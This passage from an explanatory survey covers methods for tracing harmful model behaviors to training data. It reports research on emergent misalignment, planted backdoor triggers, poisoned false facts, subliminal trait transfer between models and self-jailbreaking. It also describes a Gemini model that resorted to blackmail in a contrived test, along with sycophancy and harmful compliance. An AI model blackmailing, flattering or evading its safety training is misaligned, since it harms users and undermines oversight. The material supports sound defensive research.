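The simplest φ is the log probability of some bad answers the model gave. But these answers also contain ordinary grammar and the usual format of advice, so harmless training examples that teach either one can also score high.

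Paulo and colleagues use the contrast between good and bad answers instead. For each question, they take ten answers from the fine-tuned model and compare each rating with the average for that question. Written so that a higher φ means worse behavior,

φ = Σ (average rating − rating of answer *i*) × log p(answer *i*),

where the sum runs over all answers to all questions. Suppose three answers to a question about a burning pan of oil have ratings of 9, 8 and 1. The average is 6, so the weights are −3, −2 and 5. A training example that makes all three answers more likely by the same amount contributes nothing, because the weights add up to zero. One that raises only the log probability of the worst answer, by 0.1, contributes 0.5.

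A third target is a direction in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model reads text. Researchers can find a direction along which answers with some trait, such as malice or flattery, differ from answers without it. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each training example would move the model along such a direction.

The last option scores examples by their content, without using the trained model. WildGuard, a language model trained to recognize harmful requests and answers, gives a probability that an example is harmful. That probability doesn't depend on which model will train on the example.

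### From Concept Influence to a single dot product

Let a(x, y) be the activations of one layer for a prompt x and an answer y, and let v be the direction for the trait. The trait's strength is the dot product v · a(x, y). Concept Influence uses this strength on a few test answers as φ:

score = −∇(v · a_test) · H⁻¹gⱼ.

Kowal and colleagues derive two much cheaper scores from it:

1. Drop the Hessian, as the simplest influence scores do. This leaves −∇(v · a_test) · gⱼ.
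2. Split each gradient with the chain rule. Let J be the table that shows how each activation changes with each parameter, and let uⱼ be the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the activations. The score becomes −v · (J_test Jⱼᵀ)uⱼ.
3. Replace the product of the two tables with the identity, which leaves −v · uⱼ. The test answers no longer affect the score.
4. Training pushes the activations along −uⱼ, away from the model's own answer y′ and toward the recorded answer y. Replacing −uⱼ with that difference gives v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], called the **projection difference**.
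5. Leave out the model's own answer. This gives v · a(x, y), called the **vector filter**.

The paper's version omits the minus sign, which the fourth step needs. The third and fourth steps are also approximate, since the product of the tables may not be close to the identity and the gradient may not point exactly from one answer to the other. The derivation explains why scores that take little compute might work, but testing whether they do requires retraining.

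The fifth step can change the ranking. Suppose one recorded answer has a trait strength of 3.0 and the model's own answer to the same prompt has 2.8. A second recorded answer has a strength of 1.5, and the model's own answer to that prompt has −0.5. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, but the second has the larger projection difference, 2.0 compared with 0.2. Training on the first example would teach the model little that it doesn't already do.

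Kowal and colleagues timed each score on 1,000 training examples.

| Score | Time | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 s | Gradients and Hessian |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s | Gradients, Hessian and a direction |
| Projection difference | 142 s | Activations, a direction and a new answer to each prompt |
| Vector filter | 57 s | Activations and a direction |

The first two running times exclude estimating and inverting the Hessian, so the real gap is larger. The two faster scores also work on the original model, so people can screen a dataset before fine-tuning on it.

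### Which bad advice does the damage

Every example in the career dataset gives bad advice, so a perfect detector of such advice would flag them all equally. Paulo and colleagues asked whether some examples do more harm than others. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, the approximate form of the influence function, then removed a fifth of them and trained again. They repeated each experiment with 12 combinations of starting parameters and data order.

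| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, by WildGuard | little change |
| Least harmful, by WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing bad advice therefore made the model better or worse, depending on which advice was removed. The rise to almost 55% suggests that the least influential examples were diluting the rest. Other results fit this explanation. A model trained on a random 5% of the data was slightly more misaligned than one trained on all of it. When the 5% was chosen by score, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%.

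A model trained only on the low-scoring examples also became misaligned. When Paulo and colleagues divided the data into tenths by influence and trained on each tenth alone, misalignment tended to rise with influence across the whole range. Compared with training on a random tenth, the misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points lower for the lowest tenth and about 20 points higher for the highest.

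An example's training loss and length each predicted little or nothing about the effect of removing it, so a difficulty score would have been of little use here.

The most and least influential examples look different to a reader. One of the most influential tells a customer service worker to explain a career gap by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for an advanced one. To test this impression, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, potential harm, subtlety and the vulnerability of the person asking. Wrongness and overconfidence were moderately correlated with influence. But choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence did, so what makes an example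 influential remains mostly unexplained.

Part of the effect may come from the model learning the narrow task less well. Training on the least influential fifth of the examples also lowered the rate of bad answers to career questions, from about 95% to just under 80%. These examples may therefore teach the model less of everything, including bad career advice.

The scores also had an advantage because the same questions were used to compute them and to test the retrained models, but this seems to matter little. Scores computed from half of the questions worked about as well on the full set, and scores from one type of question worked on the others.

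### Recognizing bad advice and predicting its effect

In another experiment, half of the advice was good and half was bad. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, while EK-FAC reached 0.917. Yet when Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% of the data ranked worst by each method, removal based on EK-FAC led to a slightly lower rate of misalignment.

Suppose the mixture has 1,000 examples, 500 of them bad. Everything in WildGuard's worst fifth was bad, so removing those 200 examples would leave 300 bad ones. About 96% of EK-FAC's worst fifth was bad, so removing that fifth would leave about 308. The model trained after EK-FAC's filtering behaved slightly better despite seeing slightly more bad advice, so the bad examples EK-FAC removed must have been more damaging than those WildGuard removed.

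AUROC compares bad examples with good ones and ignores the order among the bad ones. A detector that ranks all 500 bad examples above all 500 good ones has a perfect AUROC of 1, whether the most damaging example comes first or five hundredth. But if we can remove only 200 examples, that order determines which bad examples we remove and how much removing them helps.

Detecting wrong content is therefore a different task from finding the content that causes a behavior. The difference matters less when we can remove everything that looks bad. In this mixture, for example, deleting the 500 examples that WildGuard rated most harmful would have left almost no bad advice. The effect score is more useful when the harmful part is too large to discard, when all the data looks equally bad, or when nobody knows what the bad content looks like.

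The size of WildGuard's disadvantage in the all-bad dataset is also uncertain. WildGuard learned to separate harmful text from harmless text, and nobody had calibrated it to rank pieces of bad advice by how harmful they are. Paulo and colleagues think a better judge of harmfulness may exist.

### Scores that depend on the model

Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All became misaligned. For each model, removing the most influential fifth of the data led to a lower rate of misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. For most, this gap was larger than with WildGuard's scores.

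The rankings differed between models. For advice about cars, the rank correlation between two models was usually between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and education advice, some pairs of models had negative correlations. Two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation doesn't explain the differences between models.

When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models, misalignment usually moved in the expected direction, but less than with OLMo's own scores. They found no clear advantage for models of the same family. Someone who saves compute by using a small model's scores to clean a larger model's data will therefore probably lose part of the benefit, and the example that does the most damage to one model may do much less to another.

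### Using a trait as the target

Kowal and colleagues tested their scores on four datasets, each half good and half bad. The bad halves contained biased political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and grade-school math solutions with mistakes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset, and a judge rated the models from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. The gradient-based scores used the fine-tuned model's own worst answers as the test answers.

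On all four datasets, Concept Influence separated the more damaging examples from the less damaging ones better than ordinary influence functions did. As with the career advice, a small part of the data had most of the effect. Qwen's evil score was only about 1 after training on the whole insecure-code dataset, but about ten times as high after training on the most influential subset.

The scores that take little compute did best when the bad training answers resembled the behavior in the test. For medical advice and political opinions, they beat ordinary influence functions at finding the examples that made Qwen more evil. For the math mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. One wrong solution multiplies by two to get "half as many clips." That text isn't malicious, so its activations are unlikely to point in the "evil" direction, even if training on many such mistakes moves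 the model that way. The projection difference did better than the vector filter on the math mistakes, but the gradient-based scores were more reliable.

Scores that used the trait direction correlated more strongly with one another than the two low-compute ones did with ordinary influence functions. This fits the low agreement that Schoenegger and Roth found between families of methods.

Kowal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about revenge. The model's violent answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. The researchers grouped the training examples by topic using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into often interpretable features. Ordinary influence functions gave the most weight to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence gave the most weight to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and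 crime, which consisted mostly of planted bad examples. Using the trait direction filtered out the answer's incidental content, much as contrasting good and bad answers does.

The researchers also tried ordinary data, the English part of OASST1, a collection of volunteer-written conversations in which an estimated 2% to 3% of the messages are toxic. Training Qwen2 7B on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

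The method that needed the least compute gave the best result. But part of the improvement probably didn't come from the ranking. The evil score rose with the amount of training data, so training on less data would tend to give a safer model regardless of how the data was ranked. And if 5% of the conversations are enough to teach the model to follow instructions, most of the rest are redundant for that purpose. The evil scores are also all near the bottom of a 100-point scale.

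All these scores require someone to name the trait in advance. Kowal and colleagues tried to avoid this in a small experiment. They took a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories and trained it to produce hostile text whenever a secret trigger appeared. They then compared internal features across the original and altered models, and across clean and altered data, and found features that had appeared only because of training on the planted data. Using scores based on these features, they found the planted examples with an average precision of about 0.95, without any information about the trigger. However, the planted text was conspicuous, and the comparison requires a clean dataset and a copy of the model from before the change.

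### Unsafe examples among ordinary conversations

In the experiments above, at least half of the fine-tuning data was usually bad. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, look for unsafe examples that are much rarer. They added 97 or 65 of them, depending on the experiment, to about 41,600 ordinary conversations, or roughly 0.2% of the data. Each unsafe example pairs a dangerous request with an answer that complies.

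Their method, DABUF, gives example *j* the score

η × cos(g_target, gⱼ),

where cos is the cosine similarity between two gradients, g_target is the gradient for a set of unsafe examples and η is the average step size. Since η is the same for every example, it doesn't affect the ranking.

Choosing the target is difficult. For gender bias, where the trained model's answers are short, DABUF can use those answers as the target. But a long harmful answer consists mostly of harmless words, and their gradients outweigh those of the few words that make it unsafe. BehaviorTrace had the same problem with whole responses. For long answers, DABUF therefore first screens the training data with a content judge, Llama Guard, which is a classifier similar to WildGuard. People then check the flagged examples, which number fewer than 200, and the confirmed ones become the target.

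Pan and colleagues report that DABUF's ranking was up to 7.5% better than the best competing detectors at finding the unsafe requests and answers, and up to 44.1% better at finding gender bias. Existing classifiers are built around fixed categories of harm, which may explain the larger gain for bias. Models retrained on the filtered data were also safer. A later version of the work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, addresses the cause more directly by reducing the effect of neutral words in both the target and the training examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compute gradients with respect to activations instead of parameters in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* because they consider parameter gradients too noisy.

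*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that shares two authors with DABUF, shows that the surrounding data strongly affects how well unsafe examples can be found. It hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, then added 66 to 121 look-alikes in which the request is just as dangerous but the answer is a refusal. Developers include such refusals in training data to make models safer, so a filter should keep them.

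The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three sources of unsafe examples. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores below 0.01 because so few examples are unsafe. The lower four rows use scores from Llama 3.2 1B. LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity after adjusting them for the training method, much as DABUF does.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
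|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |

The refusals hardly affected the content judges, but every other method lost at least a fifth of its score. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, similarity of activations fell from an almost perfect 0.989 to 0.585. In principle, a signed score should put refusals at the opposite end of the ranking, since training on them makes harmful answers less likely. These scores apparently reflected the subject and style that the refusals share with the unsafe examples. Contrasting a harmful answer with a refusal of the same request might cancel what they share, but the methods in the table used only unsafe examples as their target.

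Jiao and colleagues also confirmed that a model's own harmful answers can work poorly as a target. For one set of unsafe examples, the gradient-based scores from a small model fell from 0.999 or higher to 0.007 or lower, no better than guessing. Paulo and colleagues also started from the model's own answers but got useful scores, perhaps because they weighted good and bad answers in opposite directions.

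In a third test, Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that each method ranked highest and trained again. The data contained no refusals this time. The table shows, for each source of unsafe examples, how often Llama 3.1 8B's answers received the worst possible safety rating.

| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| 30 removed by WildGuard | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
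| 30 removed by LESS | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| No unsafe examples | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

LESS was a weaker detector than WildGuard, but removing the examples it chose led to a safer model. The same was true for both of the smaller models tested, on all three sources. This agrees with the results for career advice. The individual figures are noisy, though. On ToxicChat, removing only 30 of the 97 unsafe examples appears to work better than removing all of them, which is hard to explain except by variation between training runs or by changes to the ordinary data.

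Attribution did better at tracing planted false facts. Jiao and colleagues chose 20 answers, such as "Microsoft", and consistently replaced each with a wrong one, such as "Google", in half of the relevant training examples. When a model then gave a false answer, they measured what share of the responsible examples appeared in each method's top 50. With a 1-billion-parameter model, this share was 49% for the cosine similarity of gradients, 38% for similarity of activations and 31% for a keyword search. With Llama 3.1 8B, both kinds of similarity reached 63%, so gradients had no advantage despite needing more computation.

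### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Content judges work only if the text reveals the problem. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* reports that fine-tuning datasets often contain examples that look harmless but weaken a model's safety training. It searches for these examples using activations from the layers most closely tied to safety.

An extreme case is subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, discovered in models that train on other models' output. The experiment has four steps:

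1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. Have it continue random-looking sequences of numbers.
3. Remove any sequence that refers to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining sequences and ask it for its favorite animal.

The student names owls more often than before, although it has seen only numbers. Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Each training example is a valid list of numbers, but together the examples are harmful.

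A later replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), tested whether a simple classifier could distinguish sequences written by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from those of a control teacher. The classifier's AUROC was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The student learns the trait, so the data must contain some trace of it, but that trace may be too faint to detect in a single sequence.

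The effect depends on the model even more than it did in the career-advice experiments. According to Cloud and colleagues, it occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. In the replication, one Qwen model was strongly affected and a Ministral model hardly at all. Qwen also changed in unintended ways. After training on the animal data, it gave a valid answer to the question about its favorite animal only about half the time, down from 99%.

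Researchers disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns a steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's behavior when added to its activations. If this is right, scores based on a trait direction might detect such data when judges that examine its content can't. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If so, changing the training method might work better than filtering the data.

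Filtering would be difficult in any case. A typical experiment uses 10,000 sequences from the same teacher model. If each sequence carries a similar trace of the trait, no small group is responsible, and removing the top-ranked fifth would leave 8,000 sequences with the same effect. It may therefore be more useful to identify which model generated the data than to decide which examples to delete.

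A score could correctly measure how data affects one behavior and still miss planted data that changed a different one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models can pick up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. For instance, a teacher that prefers emerald might make its student more likely to name some other color. An investigator looking for the source of a preference for emerald would then find no such preference to explain, even though the data had changed the student.

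## Finding the causes of bad behavior in ordinary post-training data

Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant through post-training. They usually fine-tune it on example answers, then run preference training on pairs of answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning. The data come from many sources, each meant to teach something useful. If the model behaves badly, nobody has a list of the examples responsible, unlike in experiments where researchers plant the bad data themselves.

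The cause of a bad behavior could be a small group of examples, a weak tendency in most of the data, or something the model learned at an earlier stage, so there may be no list of harmful examples to find. Yong and Bach (2026) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that training on harmless math or coding problems can lead a model to reason its way around its safety training.

As in pruning experiments, researchers compare removing the suspected examples with removing the same number at random, because any reduction in training can weaken a behavior.

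Knowing which training stage to search also helps. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. But *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found that the values OLMo 3 7B expressed became safer during fine-tuning and less safe again during preference training.

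### Harmful answers after preference training

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a behavior of this kind in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the same developer, Ai2. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refuses harmful requests. After preference training, it still refuses plain ones but often complies if the request ends with a formatting instruction. For example, both versions always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. With "(no more than 50 words)" added, the fine-tuned version still always refused, but the preference-trained version complied 95% of the time.

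The method compares directions in the fine-tuned model's activations. Let a(x, y) be that model's average activations as it processes an answer y to a prompt x.

1. Find prompts on which only the preference-trained model complies, and only when the format instruction is present. Of 8,000 generated prompts, 150 qualified.
2. For each one, compute a(x, new answer) − a(x, old answer). The average is the behavior vector, b.
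3. For each training pair, compute dⱼ = a(xⱼ, preferred answer) − a(xⱼ, rejected answer).
4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity of b and dⱼ.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, one for complying and one for length, and b was (3, 1). A pair whose preferred answer complies and whose rejected answer refuses might have d = (2, 0), which scores 0.95. Swapping the two answers changes the score to −0.95. A pair whose answers differ only in length, with the longer one preferred, might have d = (0, 2), which scores 0.32.

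To check the vector b, Xiao and Aranguri added it to the fine-tuned model's activations. The model then gave more harmful answers, but almost only when the format instruction was present, so b captured this specific behavior and not just a general willingness to comply.

In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The way Ai2 built the dataset may have allowed this. A pool of 20 language models wrote the answers, GPT-4o graded them against a rubric, and the highest-graded answer became the preferred one.

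Xiao and Aranguri changed the data in three ways and repeated the preference training each time. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the 378,000, reduced harmful answers by 63% on 120 test prompts taken from real conversations. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78% but slightly worsened performance on grade-school math. Removing every pair with an answer from any of four suspect source models reduced harmful answers by 84%. This probably removed far more data, about 37% of the pairs if all 20 models supplied equally many answers.

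The researchers compared their ranking with two others. One used a language model to rate how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the rejected one. The other adapted LESS, the gradient method from the tests on planted data, and used the same 150 prompts as its target. Both reduced the harmful behavior. They did better than the activation method when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000. The activation method's compute also cost less, about $30 for the full dataset, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the language model ratings. The $30 excludes the cost of building the behavior vector.

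Xiao and Aranguri take the success of swapping as a sign that many of these pairs were mislabeled. But a swapped pair also trains the model to refuse, so swapping could outperform removal even if the original labels were defensible. Their examples are mixed. One of the five top-ranked pairs concerns a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which many people would consider acceptable. In one of the five lowest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer refuses to write a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show, which looks like a labeling error in the other direction.

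A ranking also doesn't explain why the model learned what it did. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* applied the same method to a case where OLMo 3 had learned to go along with a user's delusions. The top-ranked pair favored complying, and the bottom-ranked pair favored refusing. Every behavior has a highest-scoring example, so finding one doesn't explain why the examples favoring refusal had too little effect.

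### A planted test for the same kinds of method

Rosser and Lee (2026) first tested their attribution methods on planted data and then used them on ordinary fine-tuning data. For the planted test, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They compared four ways of scoring an example:

- **EK-FAC** is the gradient-based influence estimate from earlier sections.
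- **Activation shift** measures how fine-tuning changes the model's activations on the example, and compares this with the change on questions that bring out the behavior.
- **A probe** is a simple classifier trained on activations from generated answers that show the behavior strongly or show its opposite.
- **A judge**, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the example and rates it from −5 to 5.

They removed the half of the data that each method ranked highest and trained again.

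| Method | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known bad examples | 6,000 | 0% |

EK-FAC removed more bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. The result depends on which bad examples a method removes as well as how many. Paulo and colleagues' experiments also showed this, although their comparison favored EK-FAC. The misalignment rates come from 800 answers per model, so sampling error alone could produce a gap about as large as the one between EK-FAC and random removal.

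The judge could easily recognize the bad advice and had a large enough budget to remove nearly all of it, so its success is weak evidence that it would work for behaviors with no obvious source.

### Seven behaviors in ordinary fine-tuning data

For the main experiment, Rosser and Lee started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on math, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of Ai2's fine-tuning data, and chose seven behaviors that became more common:

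- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- favoring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behavior, they removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% of the examples, fine-tuned the model again and asked it 100 questions. Refusal was the only behavior that targeted removal reliably reduced more than random removal did. The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks too, but that model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored low on every behavior. In a longer test of two-sided answers, removing more and more of the judge's top-ranked examples reduced the behavior, but no faster than random removal did.

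The model did not call feelings valid any less often after 2,500 examples chosen for this behavior were removed. This is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of all the examples, or roughly 50, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern".

Rosser and Lee then fine-tuned on coding problems alone. Six of the seven behaviors still appeared, though bold text and validating feelings were less common than after full fine-tuning. The seventh, refusal, did not increase. When they combined the coding problems with the quarter of the data that ranked highest for refusal, refusals returned and were more common than in the model trained on everything except the top 10%. Refusal therefore seems to depend on a group of examples that can be found by scoring the data.

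Bold text was even simpler to test, because anyone can find it without a score. Deleting every double asterisk, the usual marker for bold, from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

### Behaviors that training brings out

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviors through faint signals in nearly all the data, so removing any quarter of it would leave enough to teach them. Alternatively, the model may already have learned an assistant persona, a set of traits that go together, and fine-tuning may only bring it out. In that case, coding problems could make the model more liberal by making it act more like an assistant.

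They favor the second explanation for OLMo 3. Its mid-training data already include conversations from an older dataset that Ai2 reused for fine-tuning. The mid-trained model also gave usable answers in the role of an assistant only 14.5% of the time. When the researchers compared only usable answers, or started the model's reasoning with "Okay," the gap between the mid-trained and fine-tuned models shrank for every behavior and closed for some.

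| Behavior | Targeted removal beats random | Appears after coding data alone | Clear gap left among usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Validating feelings | No | Partly | Yes |
| Bold text | No | Partly | Yes |
| The other four | No | Yes | No |

The persona explanation fits the last row best. It fits validating feelings less well, because another test also suggested that fine-tuning had taught this behavior. In that test, each model continued answers cut off just before the behavior. Yet targeted removal still failed, so fine-tuning can apparently teach a behavior without any small group of examples being responsible.

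To reduce the influence of mid-training, Rosser and Lee repeated some tests with the model from before that stage, which they had to fine-tune four times as long. It showed mostly the same behaviors, but coding problems alone reproduced them less fully, and removal worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings at 10% removal. We would expect both changes if mid-training had taught part of the persona.

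The small scale of the experiments limits what they show. Rosser and Lee trained only a set of added parameters (LoRA) on 1% of the data. Their fine-tuned model gave usable answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's published version, so a low score for a behavior can mean that the model isn't working as an assistant. The judge was also told to look for deference, hedging and uncritical compliance whatever behavior it was judging, which may have made it a poor detector of bold text but can't explain why deleting the asterisks failed.

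Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, also from 2026, shows more directly that removing training examples can miss a cause of bad behavior. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. When trained on answers written by another Gemini model, it often doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits were much weaker when it was trained on OLMo's original answers to the same prompts.

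They then changed small parts of the data. For the doubts about the year, they picked the 734 prompts where Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 that involved role-play. Starting from the Gemini answers, they either dropped these prompts or replaced their answers with OLMo's. Replacing the answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. When they started from OLMo's answers instead, using Gemini's for just these prompts was enough to produce the trait.

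Dropping a prompt means the model learns how to behave in that situation from the rest of the data, which contains milder forms of the same behavior. A replacement answer gives it an example of what to do instead. Google DeepMind points out that most attribution methods estimate the effect of removing a few examples. If any large enough part of the data can produce a behavior, that effect is close to zero for every example, because the remaining data still produces the behavior. The results are preliminary. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended more on the choice of prompts than on who wrote the answers.

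### Why the two studies differ

Xiao and Aranguri removed about 8% of their data and cut a behavior by more than half. Rosser and Lee removed up to 25% and usually did no better than chance, so the amount removed doesn't explain the difference.

The choice of behavior probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Xiao and Aranguri studied a model that had stopped refusing, and refusal was the one behavior that Rosser and Lee could reduce by filtering, so the studies agree on the behavior they share. Models learn to refuse or to give harmful answers from a recognizable minority of examples, which doesn't include coding problems.

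Xiao and Aranguri also chose a behavior that was absent before the training stage they edited and present after it, whereas many of the behaviors Rosser and Lee studied were already partly present. Preference data also make the search easier, because both answers respond to the same prompt and subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they share. This isn't possible with a fine-tuning example, which has only one answer. Scale may matter too, since a short LoRA run might mostly bring out what a model already does, while preference training on 378,000 pairs can teach it more.

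Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, come closest, because they tested several behaviors in one preference dataset, Ai2's Dolci. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe each answer by its features, then grouped pairs whose answers had similar features, whichever answer was preferred. For each group and each kind of feature, they calculated

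Δ = (average of u inside the group) − (average of u outside it),

where u is positive if the features appear more in preferred answers and negative if they appear more in rejected ones. A large Δ predicts that training will strengthen the feature on that kind of text. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how a Llama model's features changed after training. For a second version, which predicts changes on particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%.

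This approach doesn't require anyone to name the behavior in advance. It found pairs that favored complying with harmful requests, and the trained models did refuse such requests less often. It also found a group of pairs about fan fiction in which characters' flatulence kills the fish in a pond. According to Ai2 (2026), training made the model more willing to write such stories, a change developers would be unlikely to test for.

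Bhalla and colleagues then tried to prevent some of the changes. One method was filtering, and another was to subtract a penalty from the training reward,

r′ = r − λs,

where s measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted feature and λ sets the size of the penalty. The results depended on where the model had learned the behavior:

- **Formatting:** Preference training had increased bold text, tables and emoji. Filtering out the relevant words or symbols, or adding the penalty, brought them back to about their earlier level. Targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too.
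- **Harmful requests:** Used in reverse, to reward refusal, the penalty most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can only stop the model from learning something, while a changed reward can push it further the other way.
- **Questionable fan fiction:** Filtering out the matching pairs didn't reliably stop the increase. The earlier fine-tuning data contained a much larger group of similar stories.
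- **Sycophancy:** The model was already sycophantic before preference training. A larger penalty returned it to roughly that level, and increasing the penalty further mainly reduced its general abilities.

These results support the view that editing one stage's data can undo what that stage added but not what the model learned earlier. They also suggest that the difference between preference data and fine-tuning data matters less than it seemed, since sycophancy was hard to change even with preference pairs. Bhalla and colleagues' success with bold text is consistent with Rosser and Lee's failure, because returning bold text to its level after fine-tuning still leaves whatever the earlier stages taught.

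### Correct examples that teach the wrong rule

Sometimes the cause is a pattern across many examples, none of them wrong. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, looked for such patterns in Tülu 3, another open Ai2 model, whose fine-tuning data contain about 940,000 examples. Their tool, TURF, starts from one inappropriate answer:

1. In advance, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training answer. The tool groups similar prompt descriptions together.
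2. A language model describes the inappropriate answer and selects the features that make it inappropriate.
3. The tool finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers.
4. It counts which groups of prompt descriptions occur most often with those answers, and picks the one that best matches the original prompt.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in reply to formally worded questions that had nothing to do with programming. TURF traced this to formal vocabulary, which was a feature of the prompts in 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate", for instance, appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

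In another case, about 250 examples taught the model to reject false premises, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. The model also learned to reject true statements in the same form, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. A search for wrong labels would not find these examples, because their answers are correct. Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different amounts of this data and found that removing the rejections reduced the problem, as did adding questions about real inventions with ordinary answers. The second fix keeps the useful examples and also shows the model true premises that it should accept.

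Tülu 3 often ends solutions to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in 93% of the training examples with that structure, more than 100,000 in all. When they trained a model without the phrase, the model never used it. Deleting bold markers from OLMo 3's data had no such effect, perhaps because bold text, unlike this phrase in this position, is common in earlier training data.

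Most of the patterns TURF finds are correlations, and Murray and colleagues confirmed only a few by retraining. They traced behaviors only to the fine-tuning data, but the patterns they followed through preference training and reinforcement learning usually persisted, though some became stronger and others weaker.

### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

Bad content can also be useful in training. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data, as developers often do, made a model less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at recognizing it.

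Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked how such filtering affects later correction. Their hypothesis concerns the directions that represent concepts in a model's activations. A model has more concepts to represent than dimensions to put them in, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

where v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and the maximum is over all other concepts. If toxicity had an entanglement of 0.8 with slang, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity would also move them 0.8 units away from slang. In a tiny artificial model, the entanglement of a rare concept fell as its share of the training data grew.

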